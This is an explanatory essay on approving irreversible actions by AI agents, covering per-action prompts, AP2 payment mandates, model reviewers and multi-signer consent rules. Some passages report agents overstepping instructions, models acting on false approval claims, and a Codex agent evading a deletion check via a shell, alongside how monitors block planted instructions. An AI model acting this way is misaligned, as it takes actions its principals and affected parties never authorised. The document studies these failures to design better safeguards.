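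Some affected parties can also protect themselves. Shavit and colleagues suggested that the airline in their example could have required a human's consent before selling the ticket. Some sellers have since gone further. In November 2026, United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site, as Constantin reports. These companies can block agents because each purchase has to pass through their own systems. Ben and Carla can't block the deletion this way because it doesn't have to pass through any system they control.

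Deciding whom an agent should ask is harder when a company runs the agent for its customers. OpenAI's Presence, a product for building such agents, lets the company decide when the agent needs approval. A customer may make a request and know exactly what they want, while someone at the company approves it and is responsible for the result.

Even when one person has both, the view assumes that users judge well what they approve. In Microsoft's study, one participant noticed that the agent took aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust the answer anyway. Only a few dollars were at stake, but a user could treat a deletion prompt the same way.

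The view also assumes that the user has the right to decide alone. Holding Ana responsible might get Ben some money for his lost work, but it would not restore the files or show that she had the right to delete them.

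## The case for permission given in advance

A user can also give permission before the agent starts work. On this second view, people should set limits once, and the agent should interrupt them only when an action would exceed those limits.

### Why answer once

Supporters of advance permission argue that people pay less attention to prompts when they see them often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. The gap suggests that people think harder about a whole task than about one command, though plans may simply contain more to object to.

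Agents also work while their users are busy or asleep. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that frequent requests for approval stop people from starting a large task and walking away. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) says that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Similarly, someone who wants a shopping agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100 may be asleep when it does, and the offer may end before they wake up.

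Software is also better than a tired reader at enforcing a simple limit. A program that compares a price of $240 with a limit of $200 gives the same answer the thousandth time as the first. But it can't enforce "don't delete anything important" this way, because that instruction doesn't give it a specific limit to compare against.

Something other than the agent also has to enforce the limit. If a user pastes a card number into the agent's instructions and adds "spend no more than $200", the limit depends on the agent obeying. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the booking service store the card and enforce the limit. The general idea, which the paper calls authenticated delegation, is that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person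 has permitted the action. The design extends OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting one program use a person's account with another.

Telling the service about an agent's limits can also prevent mistakes unrelated to spending. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can only read text, so it skips a specialist's video. It adds a standard caveat to its diagnosis, but the doctor overlooks the caveat. If the login had included the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

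### Buying while the buyer is away

A mandate is a signed record, made in advance, of what an agent may do for someone. Google announced the best-known system of mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The first version covered card payments that the buyer approved on the spot. The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also covers purchases made when the buyer is absent. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for login standards. The alliance is using it and a related design from Mastercard to develop standards for agent payments.

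Each purchase needs a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy and where, and a payment mandate, which covers how much it may pay, to whom and by what method. Both start out "open", meaning that they contain limits but no particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample in which an agent may buy one pair of limited-edition sneakers within the next hour. Without the technical fields, the open payment mandate looks like this:

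```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD",
      "min": 0,
      "max": 20000
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "name": "Demo Merchant" }]
    }
  ],
  "exp": 1777345957
}
```

The maximum is $200, because the protocol counts in cents. Elsewhere, the same documentation gives 100.50 as an example for this field. A developer who followed that example could set a limit wrong by a factor of 100, and the software would enforce it.

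The agent drafts the limits, and a "trusted surface" shows them to the buyer. This is a screen that runs ordinary code without a language model, such as a wallet app, so the agent can't sign for the buyer. The buyer confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and leaves. Once the agent has found the sneakers, several parties sign and check different documents:

| Document | Who signs it | Who checks it | What it covers |
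|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The buyer's wallet, or the company that provides the agent | The merchant | Acceptable items and shops |
| Open payment mandate | The same | The wallet or other source of the card, and the payment processor | Maximum amount, payees and payment methods |
| Checkout | The merchant | The merchant, against its current cart | The exact items and the price, here $199 |
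| Closed mandates | The agent | Whoever checks the matching open mandate | That the agent is using the buyer's limits for this checkout |

The open mandates include the agent's public key, so another program that stole them couldn't use them. The closed mandates contain a fingerprint of the checkout, so nobody can reuse them for a different cart.

With the buyer absent, the merchant can therefore check that someone it trusts signed the limits, that the right agent is presenting them, and that the items and the shop fall within them. It doesn't check the $200 limit, which is the payment side's job. This division helps buyers, because a merchant that knew the maximum could raise its price to match. But a merchant that processes its own payments would still see the limit.

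A valid signature proves less if it comes from the agent's provider, because the merchant has to trust that the provider showed the limits to the buyer and got approval. The merchant also can't tell whether the agent chose well. AP2 is designed on the assumption that attackers will sometimes manipulate agents, and it relies on the limits to cap the damage.

An agent could get around the cap by using the same open mandate twice. The protocol forbids the agent to submit a second purchase until the first has been rejected, and calls for ordinary code in the shopping app to enforce this. Wallets and card networks may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. If the app's check failed and neither the wallet nor the card network rejected the second purchase, the agent could buy two pairs of sneakers on one $200 mandate.

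The current limits also suit some purchases better than others. The documentation gives the example of buying two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to write, but "close to the main stage" is harder because version 0.2 can restrict a purchase only to named shops and listed items. A developer could define a new kind of limit, but a merchant that didn't recognise it would have to treat the check as failed. A merchant that is unsure whether the limits allow a purchase can also call the buyer back to approve the final cart.

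Mandates are most useful if merchants insist on them. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires a merchant to refuse any purchase that lacks a checkout mandate once both sides have agreed to use mandates. Card payments may get something similar. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework to show merchants, card issuers and networks what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

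### Permissions that stay in force

A mandate for one pair of sneakers is used up when the agent buys them. For repeated work, a user can grant a standing permission, which lets matching actions go ahead without another question. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises tying each one to a specific command, a pattern for its arguments, or a resource. AP2 adds limits on amount and time. Ana might consider these:

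| Limit | Narrow enough | Too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Run the project's code formatter | Run any Python program |
| Resource | Move files from Ana's "Drafts" folder to the bin | Move any file to the bin |
| Amount | Pay the web host up to $40 per invoice and $480 in total | Pay whatever the web host charges |
| Expiry | Until 31 December | Until Ana remembers to cancel it |

The permission needs a limit on each payment and a limit on the total, because an agent with only the first could pay 100 invoices of $40 each. The total is harder to enforce. A program can check one invoice against a $40 limit without any other information, but to enforce a $480 total it needs a record of every earlier payment. If Ana let the agent use two cards from different banks, the payments through each bank could stay under $480 while the agent spent almost twice that.

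AWS recommends refusing "wildcard" permissions, which cover every future action of a given type, because they remove human oversight of those actions. But Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which can do almost anything the user can. People may therefore grant standing permissions carelessly, which does more damage than carelessly approving a single action.

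AWS also recommends making riskier actions ineligible for standing permission, or requiring fresh confirmation at regular intervals. It counts deletions, financial transactions and messages to outsiders as higher risk. Under that guidance, Ana's agent could tidy her drafts for months on one permission but couldn't use that permission to purge the workspace.

### Letting another model answer

Fixed rules can't cover every command, so some products give the remaining decisions to a model reviewer, a second language model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude Code's auto mode uses one, and Anthropic made that mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps.

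In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only actions and edits to files inside the user's project skip the review. Most other actions go through a quick first check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews that action again, reasoning through it before deciding. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

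The second check reduces needless interruptions. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the second check also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the first check alone missed 6.6%, and the two together missed 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. A model reviewer therefore has trouble telling approval from consent, and a click on its own doesn't show which of the two the user gave.

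Anthropic also compared the reviewer with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 110 cases, both would have let the command through. The gap is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were working in a practice environment, so people protecting their own projects may well do better.

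The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

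The reviewer can also miss that someone like Ben has a stake in an action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and the results of its calls. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action, and keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. But if Ana's agent looked up the workspace and learned that Ben co-owned it, the reviewer wouldn't see this because it would be in a tool result.

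The default rules require the reviewer to block changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create, but the reviewer's main test is whether the user authorized the action. If Ana wrote "permanently delete the old project workspace and everything in it", the reviewer would probably treat that as sufficient authorization.

AWS is more cautious about using a model in this role. It wants the final decision on which actions need a person's approval to be made by fixed rules, because planted text could cause a model to classify a risky request as harmless. Anthropic reduces that risk by hiding tool results from the model, but this also removes information that might have justified a block.

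### Making the question less important

Another option is to make the action reversible, so that a wrong answer does less harm. A snapshot is a copy taken just before the action, and a rollback restores the earlier state from that copy or from a log of changes. A delay postpones the permanent effect for a fixed time so that someone can cancel it.

Claude Code relies on this idea when it lets edits inside a project skip the review. Programmers usually keep their projects under version control, which stores earlier copies of the files and shows what changed. Some commands discard work that version control hasn't saved yet. Before one of these commands runs, the reviewer receives a list of the unsaved changes, because there may be no other copy.

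The storage company could similarly copy the 212 files, hide the workspace, tell both owners, and wait 60 days before the purge. Ana's agent could then finish its task without a prompt, and Ben would have two months to object. This seems better than asking Ana to confirm, as long as Ben reads the notice. The agent must not be able to delete the copy, or one mistake could destroy both the workspace and its backup.

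However, a delay only postpones the permanent step, and somebody still pays for the storage. It can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If Carla had asked for her records to be deleted, the company would still keep them for another 60 days. A snapshot also can't undo an email that someone has already read.

### Ana's task as a mandate

AP2 defines mandates only for payments, but AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows developers to define new types for other uses. The IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), a draft without the status of a standard, proposes a similar record for agents in general. Suppose Ana is about to go on holiday and wants her agent to close the workspace once nobody is using it. An invented mandate in the style of AP2 might read:

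```json
{
  "vct": "com.example.workspace_closure.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "com.example.allowed_workspaces",
      "allowed": ["old-project"]
    },
    {
      "type": "com.example.unused_for",
      "min_days": 90
    },
    {
      "type": "com.example.copy_first",
      "owner": "ana",
      "destination": "ana-archive"
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(public key of Ana's agent)" },
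  "iat": 1796083200,
  "exp": 1796688000
}
```

The last two numbers make the mandate valid from 1 to 8 December 2026. Ana signs it on a trusted surface and leaves. On 4 December, the workspace reaches 90 days without use. Her agent copies her files to the archive, signs a closed mandate and sends both mandates to the storage company, which checks the signatures, the workspace, the dates and the copy. All the checks pass, so the company deletes Ben's files.

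The mandate worked as Ana wrote it. Her signature proves that she agreed to the closure, but she can't sign away Ben's interest in his own work. If the company noticed the second owner, it could refuse the mandate and call Ana back, as a merchant can with a buyer. Ana could then give a better-informed answer, but the company still wouldn't have Ben's.

Another weakness of giving permission in advance is that Ana couldn't learn from the agent's work before she answered. She had forgotten about Carla's records when she set the limits, so no limit mentions personal data. AP2's rules block an action when the company doesn't understand a limit, but not when the relevant limit was never written. A prompt just before the purge might at least have shown Ana a folder called "Client records".

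Ana could reduce both problems by listing what the agent may delete and barring it from deleting anything else. If her permission covered only files she had created, the agent would leave Ben's files alone. But the workspace would have to stay open to hold them, and the agent would still delete Carla's records if Ana had typed them in herself.

### Limits from everyone involved

Supporters of advance permission can reply that the other parties should set limits too. Ben could tell the storage company that nobody may delete his files without giving him 30 days' notice. Carla could ask it to keep her records until her dispute is over. The company would then check Ana's mandate against these limits, and nobody would have to answer a prompt in the middle of the night.

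A purchase under AP2 already works a little like this. The merchant signs the checkout, the buyer sets the limits, and the wallet runs its own check before it releases money. Each can stop the sale by refusing to do its part. Ben and Carla cannot stop the purge this way, so the storage company would have to build their limits into its own process.

The company couldn't rely on Ana's agent to present those limits. In AP2, the agent chooses which mandates to present and reveals only the relevant parts. That works for permissions, because an agent that presents none is refused. But Ana's agent has no reason to present Ben's objection and may have no record of it. The company would have to store the objection itself and check it just before the purge, in case Ben had changed or withdrawn it.

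The company would also have to connect each limit to the right person and the right files. Ben has an account, and the company's records probably show which files he uploaded. Carla may have no account, so the company would need a way to confirm who she is and find her records inside other people's documents. Her limit would need rewriting as well, because software can check a date but can't tell when a dispute is over.

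Limits can also conflict. If Ben wants to keep the client records and Carla wants them deleted, checking their signatures won't settle who should prevail. Someone has to decide beforehand whose limit takes priority, and because that decision is about their rights, the software can only apply it.

The hardest case may be the most common one, in which Ben and Carla have set no limits because they have barely thought about the workspace in years. If the company treats silence as permission, Ben loses his files because he didn't object to something he didn't know about. If it treats silence as refusal, Ana's agent has to stop until somebody asks him.

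## The case for asking every party with a stake

On the third view, everyone entitled to refuse an irreversible action must approve it before the system lets it proceed, because nobody should lose what is theirs by failing to object in time. Ana's approval would cover only her own files, so someone would have to ask Ben about his.

### Why one person's yes may not be enough

Most consent mechanisms assume a single event in which one person agrees to let one service do one thing. The experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 thought this assumption fits agents poorly in several ways. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent sends a user's address to one provider while trying to book a restaurant. The booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first provider still has the address. If the user withdraws consent partway through a task, other agents working on it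 may carry on because the withdrawal never reached them.

The experts also concluded that when an agent acts for several people, "group consent and negotiation protocols become necessary". They raised the case of bystanders, people whom an agent affects even though they have never used it. Carla is a bystander in this sense, and the experts left open whose consent should govern an agent's effects on people like her.

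Experts at the three-day workshop listed and grouped risks, so the results show what specialists worry about but not how often agents harm bystanders. The experts also warned that asking for explicit consent to every decision would probably fail, as cookie banners did. For sensitive decisions, Jenkins and colleagues suggest making people prove who they are instead of clicking yes, and building fixed checks into the code around certain actions. Both measures suit a rule that covers only the few actions nobody can undo.

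*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) makes a more philosophical argument, starting from the principle that "no entity should be bound by a commitment it did not authorize". Taken literally, this requires everyone the decision affects to agree.

### Who counts as affected

Farzulla would identify the affected parties before the decision by asking who is exposed to its consequences. Waiting to see who complains would miss Ben and Carla, who may only hear about the deletion afterwards.

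Under this principle, a missing answer can't count as a yes, and a yes to one thing doesn't count as a yes to another. If Ana offers Ben a choice between deleting the files today and deleting them on Friday, and he picks Friday, he has agreed to the date but not to the deletion. Farzulla therefore asks who chose the options as well as who chose among them.

The principle also gives each party a weight according to its stake. If *s* is the size of a party's stake, the share of the total that agrees is:

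```
q = (sum of s for the parties that agree) / (sum of s for all affected parties)
```

A decision passes if *q* reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose Ben's stake is 5, Carla's is 3 and Ana's is 2, leaving aside the storage company. If Ana and Ben agree and Carla refuses, *q* is 7/10, which is enough for a two-thirds majority. If someone then revises the estimate of Carla's stake to 5, *q* falls to 7/12, or about 58%, and the decision fails even though nothing else has changed.

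The axiom sets the threshold at 1. Farzulla calls any lower threshold a relaxation, because it binds some people without their agreement. At 1, the size of a stake doesn't matter, since anyone with a stake above zero can block the decision.

This is a moral premise, and Farzulla doesn't claim to have proved it. The paper also proposes a formula for predicting friction between agents, but the formula did worse than a simpler model in simulations. The simulations couldn't have supported or undermined the premise, because none of the simulated agents gave or refused consent.

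### Turning the principle into a rule

Software needs a list of whose agreement is enough. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, set out a precise way to write one. For each protected action *x*, such as closing the workspace, the list contains one or more qualified signer sets. Each set is a group of people or organisations whose joint yes is sufficient. The tool that would carry out the action first checks a signed proof:

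```
valid(proof, x) = the proof is bound to x
                  AND the proof is fresh
                  AND its signers include every member
                      of at least one qualified set for x
```

"Bound" means that the signatures cover this particular action, object and version, so if Ben agreed to close one workspace, Ana couldn't use his signature to close another. "Fresh" means that the proof hasn't expired. Two signatures from the same person count as one.

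The authority cut is the size of the smallest qualified set, which is the number of signers an attacker would have to compromise to get a false claim through the check. The cut is one if a single signer is enough, and two under a two-of-three quorum. This assumes that each signer controls their own key. If Ben's password is saved in Ana's browser, an attacker who takes over her computer can sign for both of them.

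The table shows the main options for the workspace. It leaves out the storage company, which runs the purge and could decline under any of these rules.

| Rule | Who can close the workspace | Authority cut | Who has a veto | Who can be overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either owner | Ana alone, or Ben alone | 1 | Nobody | Carla and the other owner |
| Both owners | Ana and Ben together | 2 | Ana and Ben | Carla |
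| Two of three | Any two of Ana, Ben and Carla | 2 | Nobody | Whichever of them disagrees |
| Unanimity | Ana, Ben and Carla together | 3 | All three | Nobody |

The second and third rules have the same authority cut but very different effects on Ben. Under the two-of-three rule, Ana and Carla can delete his work against his will. Carla might well agree, since she may want her own records gone and has nothing to lose from deleting Ben's files. The authority cut measures protection against forged approvals, so a rule can score well on it and still be unfair to one of the people it covers.

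Rules of this kind also provide no direct way to object. According to UPC's *Distributed Protocols*, a set of university notes on secret sharing, any group that contains an authorized group is itself authorized, so adding a participant can never remove authorization. If the rule requires only the two owners' approval, the check will pass once they approve, even if Carla sends the company a signed refusal. For her refusal to count, the company must either require her approval or check separately for objections.

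The company could avoid some of these problems by splitting the action. Deleting Ana's files would need Ana's consent, deleting Ben's files would need Ben's, and deleting the client records would need Carla's. Nobody would decide about files they had no stake in, and Ben could keep his own work without stopping Ana from clearing out hers. But some files can't be separated by person. Ana and Ben may have written a report together, and Ben's notes on the project may contain Carla's personal data.

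### What happened when agents faced a signature check

Zhu and colleagues tested how agents behave when the evidence of approval is bad. In one example, an agent handles a $100 expense claim. It receives a message that the claim has been approved, but can't see the ledger that shows whether this is true. It can request the payment, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

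Each of four models faced 240 cases in which the message was false and the proof invalid. The difference between what the models requested and what the tool carried out was large:

| Model | Requested the protected action | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are expected, because the researchers built the tool to reject every invalid proof. The more informative middle column shows that two of the models would have gone ahead in more than half of the cases if the decision had been left to them. Newer models may do better, but a company that checks signatures in ordinary code doesn't have to depend on that.

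A rejection also didn't have to stop the task. After each of 257 rejections, the researchers showed the agent the true state of the records, and it chose a safe next step every time. Recovering without this information would be harder, but a storage company could give the same help by returning "Ben has not approved this" instead of a bare error.

The check can't verify whether a signed statement is true. In a separate test with Llama, false claims always led to the action when enough signers were compromised, and never did when too few were. Claude and Nemotron didn't qualify for the main part of this test, partly because the entry criteria screened out cautious behaviour. The result therefore confirms how the check works but provides little evidence about models in general.

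This can happen in the workspace without an attacker. Suppose Ana wrongly believes she has backed up all of Ben's files and tells him so, and he signs. The tool accepts his approval because the signature is genuine, recent and bound to the right workspace, but Ben hasn't consented to losing his only copies.

Requiring more signers can hold up an action even when everything is in order. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude went ahead in only 0.8% of the cases in which the claim was true. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a possible loss of usefulness. An agent that is too wary of joint approvals would leave people waiting after they had all said yes.

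### Rules on paper and power in practice

A list of required signers helps only if no one can get around it. Suppose the storage company requires both owners' approval to close a workspace but lets either owner remove the other. Ana's agent could remove Ben and then close the workspace with only Ana's approval.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such gaps. For each outcome, the method identifies minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups that can bring the outcome about but would fail if any member dropped out. In the example, the rule names Ana and Ben, but the minimal sufficient coalition is Ana alone. The agent and a second model that reviews its actions would also count as participants.

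The researchers applied this method to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They used a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords.

Some settings had less effect than users might expect from their names. In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the agent and its user could together bring about 597 of the outcomes, and 279 of those required the user. "Full Access" added only two outcomes, but let the agent bring about all 599 alone. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the agent's file-editing tool, but the agent could still edit files by typing commands. It could therefore bring about the same 537 outcomes alone as in the normal mode. Gemini's planning mode also removed the command line, which cut the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

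Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. A helper agent started by Codex gets the same powers as the main one, so either can act without the other. Chen and colleagues call this replication and contrast it with separation, in which actions need the new participant's agreement. Gemini's optional model reviewer is an example of separation because, when it is turned on, most actions need its agreement as well as the agent's. If Ana's assistant asked two helper agents whether to close the workspace and both agreed, it would still have only Ana's authority.

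The study also shows why it matters where a check is placed. Codex normally catches a forced-deletion command and may send it for review. But the agent could open a command line first and type the same command there, where Codex didn't check it. Inside the project folder, the agent could then delete files without review. Outside it, a sandbox (a barrier that limits what running programs can reach) still blocked the deletion until the reviewer agreed. The check that Ben has agreed therefore belongs at the storage company's commit point, not in Ana's client. Chen and colleagues reported the Codex problem privately to OpenAI in September 2026.

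A coalition of two in Codex usually means the agent and its own user, and none of the 13 configurations requires approval from someone in Ben's position. The method counts a reviewer who approves everything as a full participant. If the researchers missed a route to some outcome, that outcome may need fewer people than they reported.

### Two-person rules and approval teams

Organisations required several approvals long before AI agents existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures that many organisations follow. It includes dual authorization for wiping storage media, one of the least reversible computer operations. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces a similar rule for moving or deleting audit records.

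Dual authorization, also called dual control or two-person control, means that two authorized people must approve an action before it happens. According to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, it is meant to reduce the risk from insiders. Organisations should consider rotating the role, because two people who always approve together may start to collude.

Separation of duties is broader than dual control, in which two people approve the same step. It gives different parts of a process to different people so that no one person can abuse the whole process. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* gives the example of keeping the staff who control access to a system separate from those who audit it.

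Quorums are a compromise between letting anyone act and requiring everyone to agree. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, considered a company that signs its cheques with a secret digital key. Giving every executive a copy is convenient but makes the key easy to misuse. Requiring all of them to cooperate prevents this, but is inconvenient. The usual solution was to require any three signatures, and Shamir showed how to divide the key so that any three executives could use their pieces together to sign.

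Suppose the secret is 7 and the quorum is two out of three executives. The company picks a random slope, such as 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The executives receive the points at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, where *y* is 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can work out the line and find its value at *x* = 0, which is 7. One executive alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could have any value at *x* = 0. To make this strictly true, the real scheme uses arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number. A larger quorum uses a curve that takes as many points to determine as there are people in the quorum.

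Shamir's scheme can also give some people more weight than others. If signing a cheque takes three shares, and the president holds three, a vice-president two and other executives one each, the president can sign alone. The signature looks the same whoever took part, which is fine for a cheque. But a record of consent has to show that Ben himself agreed, so separate signatures suit the workspace better.

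Cloud companies now sell similar controls. In AWS's Multi-party approval, a protected operation waits until enough members of an approval team agree. AWS requires a team of three to 20 people and at least two approvals. If the team agrees, the system carries out the operation with the requester's own permissions, according to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, so approval doesn't give the requester any new power. Otherwise, the system rejects the request.

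The feature first covered backups, and AWS has since extended it to the root certificates that its payment service trusts (AWS, 2026). Snowflake, a data company, has a similar process in which the system blocks the command and returns a request number, the requester gives a business reason, and approvers then vote (Classmethod, 2026).

People on approval teams also change jobs or stop paying attention, and a company may find out only when it urgently needs their approval. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduced test requests that let administrators check who still responds. A storage company could similarly ask co-owners once a year to confirm their contact details.

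This experience shows that software can hold an action until several people approve it, and that organisations find this worthwhile. It is weaker evidence for asking outsiders, because dual control protects an organisation from its own staff and the organisation chooses the approvers. A bank that requires two employees to release a payment doesn't ask the customer's business partner. Asking Ben and Carla would use the same mechanism for a different purpose.

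### When someone refuses

One objection is that a veto lets each person hold up everyone else. Ben could demand $500 for his consent, or refuse because he is still angry about how the project ended. He could also delay the closure by not answering, even if he didn't care about the files. Shamir also warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group.

A quorum reduces each party's power to block an action but makes approvals easier to forge. If *k* of *n* people must agree, an attacker has to compromise *k* of them to forge an approval, and *n* − *k* + 1 people can block a genuine request. With five approvers and a quorum of three, both forging and blocking an approval take three people. Requiring all five makes forgery much harder but lets any one of them block the action.

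Farzulla accepts that unanimity may be unworkable and asks only that nobody describe a lower threshold as everyone's consent. An organisation can use a majority rule, compare its drawbacks with those of unanimity, and admit that the majority rule overrides some people. In an emergency, it should record why it lowered the threshold, when the exception ends and what remedy is available to those who did not consent.

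How much a holdout matters depends on what happens while the action is on hold. If Ben refuses, Ana keeps paying for a workspace she no longer wants, but if she overrides him, he may lose his work for good. That difference is a good reason to give him a veto over his own files, though his veto could harm Carla if she wants her records deleted.

Waiting for consent can itself cause irreversible harm. A company that finds its customer database leaking can't wait for every customer to approve a shutdown. NIST advises organisations to weigh the risk of dual authorization where safety requires an immediate response, and AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* advises against using the feature for operations that can't wait. A workable version of this view therefore needs an emergency exception, but a narrow one, because an agent under pressure to finish a task could otherwise treat a deadline as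 an emergency.

### Who chooses the approvers

Someone must also decide who is on the list of approvers. Zhu and colleagues take the qualified signer sets as given, and their check works the same way whether the list is fair or unfair. If Ana could choose the approvers, she could name two friends and get a valid proof.

According to AWS's *Administrator tasks for Multi-party approval* (2026), an administrator picks the first approvers and sets how many must approve a request, and the team must approve any later change. This would stop Ana from removing Ben once he was on the list, but not from leaving him off at the start.

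Farzulla proposes a register that covers each stage of a decision, from setting the agenda to hearing appeals. For each stage, it would record who was in control, whom the decision affected and what they had agreed to. Ben could then see that Ana had drawn up the list without him, but somebody would still have to decide whom to include.

The choice matters most under unanimity, because even the person with the smallest stake has a full veto. The workspace might contain an email that mentions Carla's colleague, an invoice from a printing company and a photograph with a stranger in the background. Deleting the files could affect all three, and if each can block the deletion, people could rarely close a shared workspace. Supporters can avoid this by giving a veto only to people entitled to refuse, rather than to everyone affected, but their view then depends on law and contracts to determine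 who is entitled.

The storage company is probably in the best position to draw up the list of approvers, but it has a reason to keep the list short, because contacting each extra person costs money. It could at least set the rule for who goes on the list when a workspace is created, before anyone knows who will want to delete what. That would put Ana and Ben on the list from the first day, but not Carla, whose records arrived later.

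## Do people judge what they approve?

Adding approvers protects Ben and Carla only if the approvers would refuse a bad request. Researchers can test this by showing people a mix of good and bad requests and comparing how often they approve each kind. Someone who judges well approves nearly all the good requests and few of the bad ones. If someone approves both kinds equally often, we can't tell from their approval whether a request is good.

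### How much the evidence matters

Hossain and colleagues ran a test like this with 80 volunteers and published it in November 2026. Each volunteer reviewed 12 actions that an agent proposed to take with email, documents or purchases. Six were legitimate, and six were unsafe because they would break a restriction the user had set.

Many of the unsafe requests were like the earlier invoice case, where the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file of raw invoice rows, although the user had allowed only summary totals. Such a request looks fine on its own and is forbidden only because of an earlier step.

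Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people on each. The first, a plain prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file name and recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a log of every earlier step. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect just above the buttons.

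| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, a reviewer with a plain prompt sees only a file going to an approved auditor. The log includes the step in which the agent selected the raw rows, but the reviewer has to find that step and connect it to the attachment. The ledger includes that connection: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The action isn't labeled a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

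People showed some judgment even with the plain prompt, approving legitimate requests about 1.7 times as often as unsafe ones. With the ledger, the ratio was about 3.5.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for factors such as the type and length of the task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may be no better than the log. For violations that depended on several intermediate steps, people approved seven of 30 with either interface.

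The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work. If only ten requests in 1,000 were unsafe, a reviewer at the ledger's rates would stop seven or eight of them but also refuse about 140 legitimate requests, which few people would keep doing for long.

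The ledger also depends on software to find the connection between the steps. In a separate test, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

### Faster checks and false confidence

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen where Magentic-UI users review the agent's work. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked each to the evidence for it, and marked each requirement as completed, unknown or contradicted.

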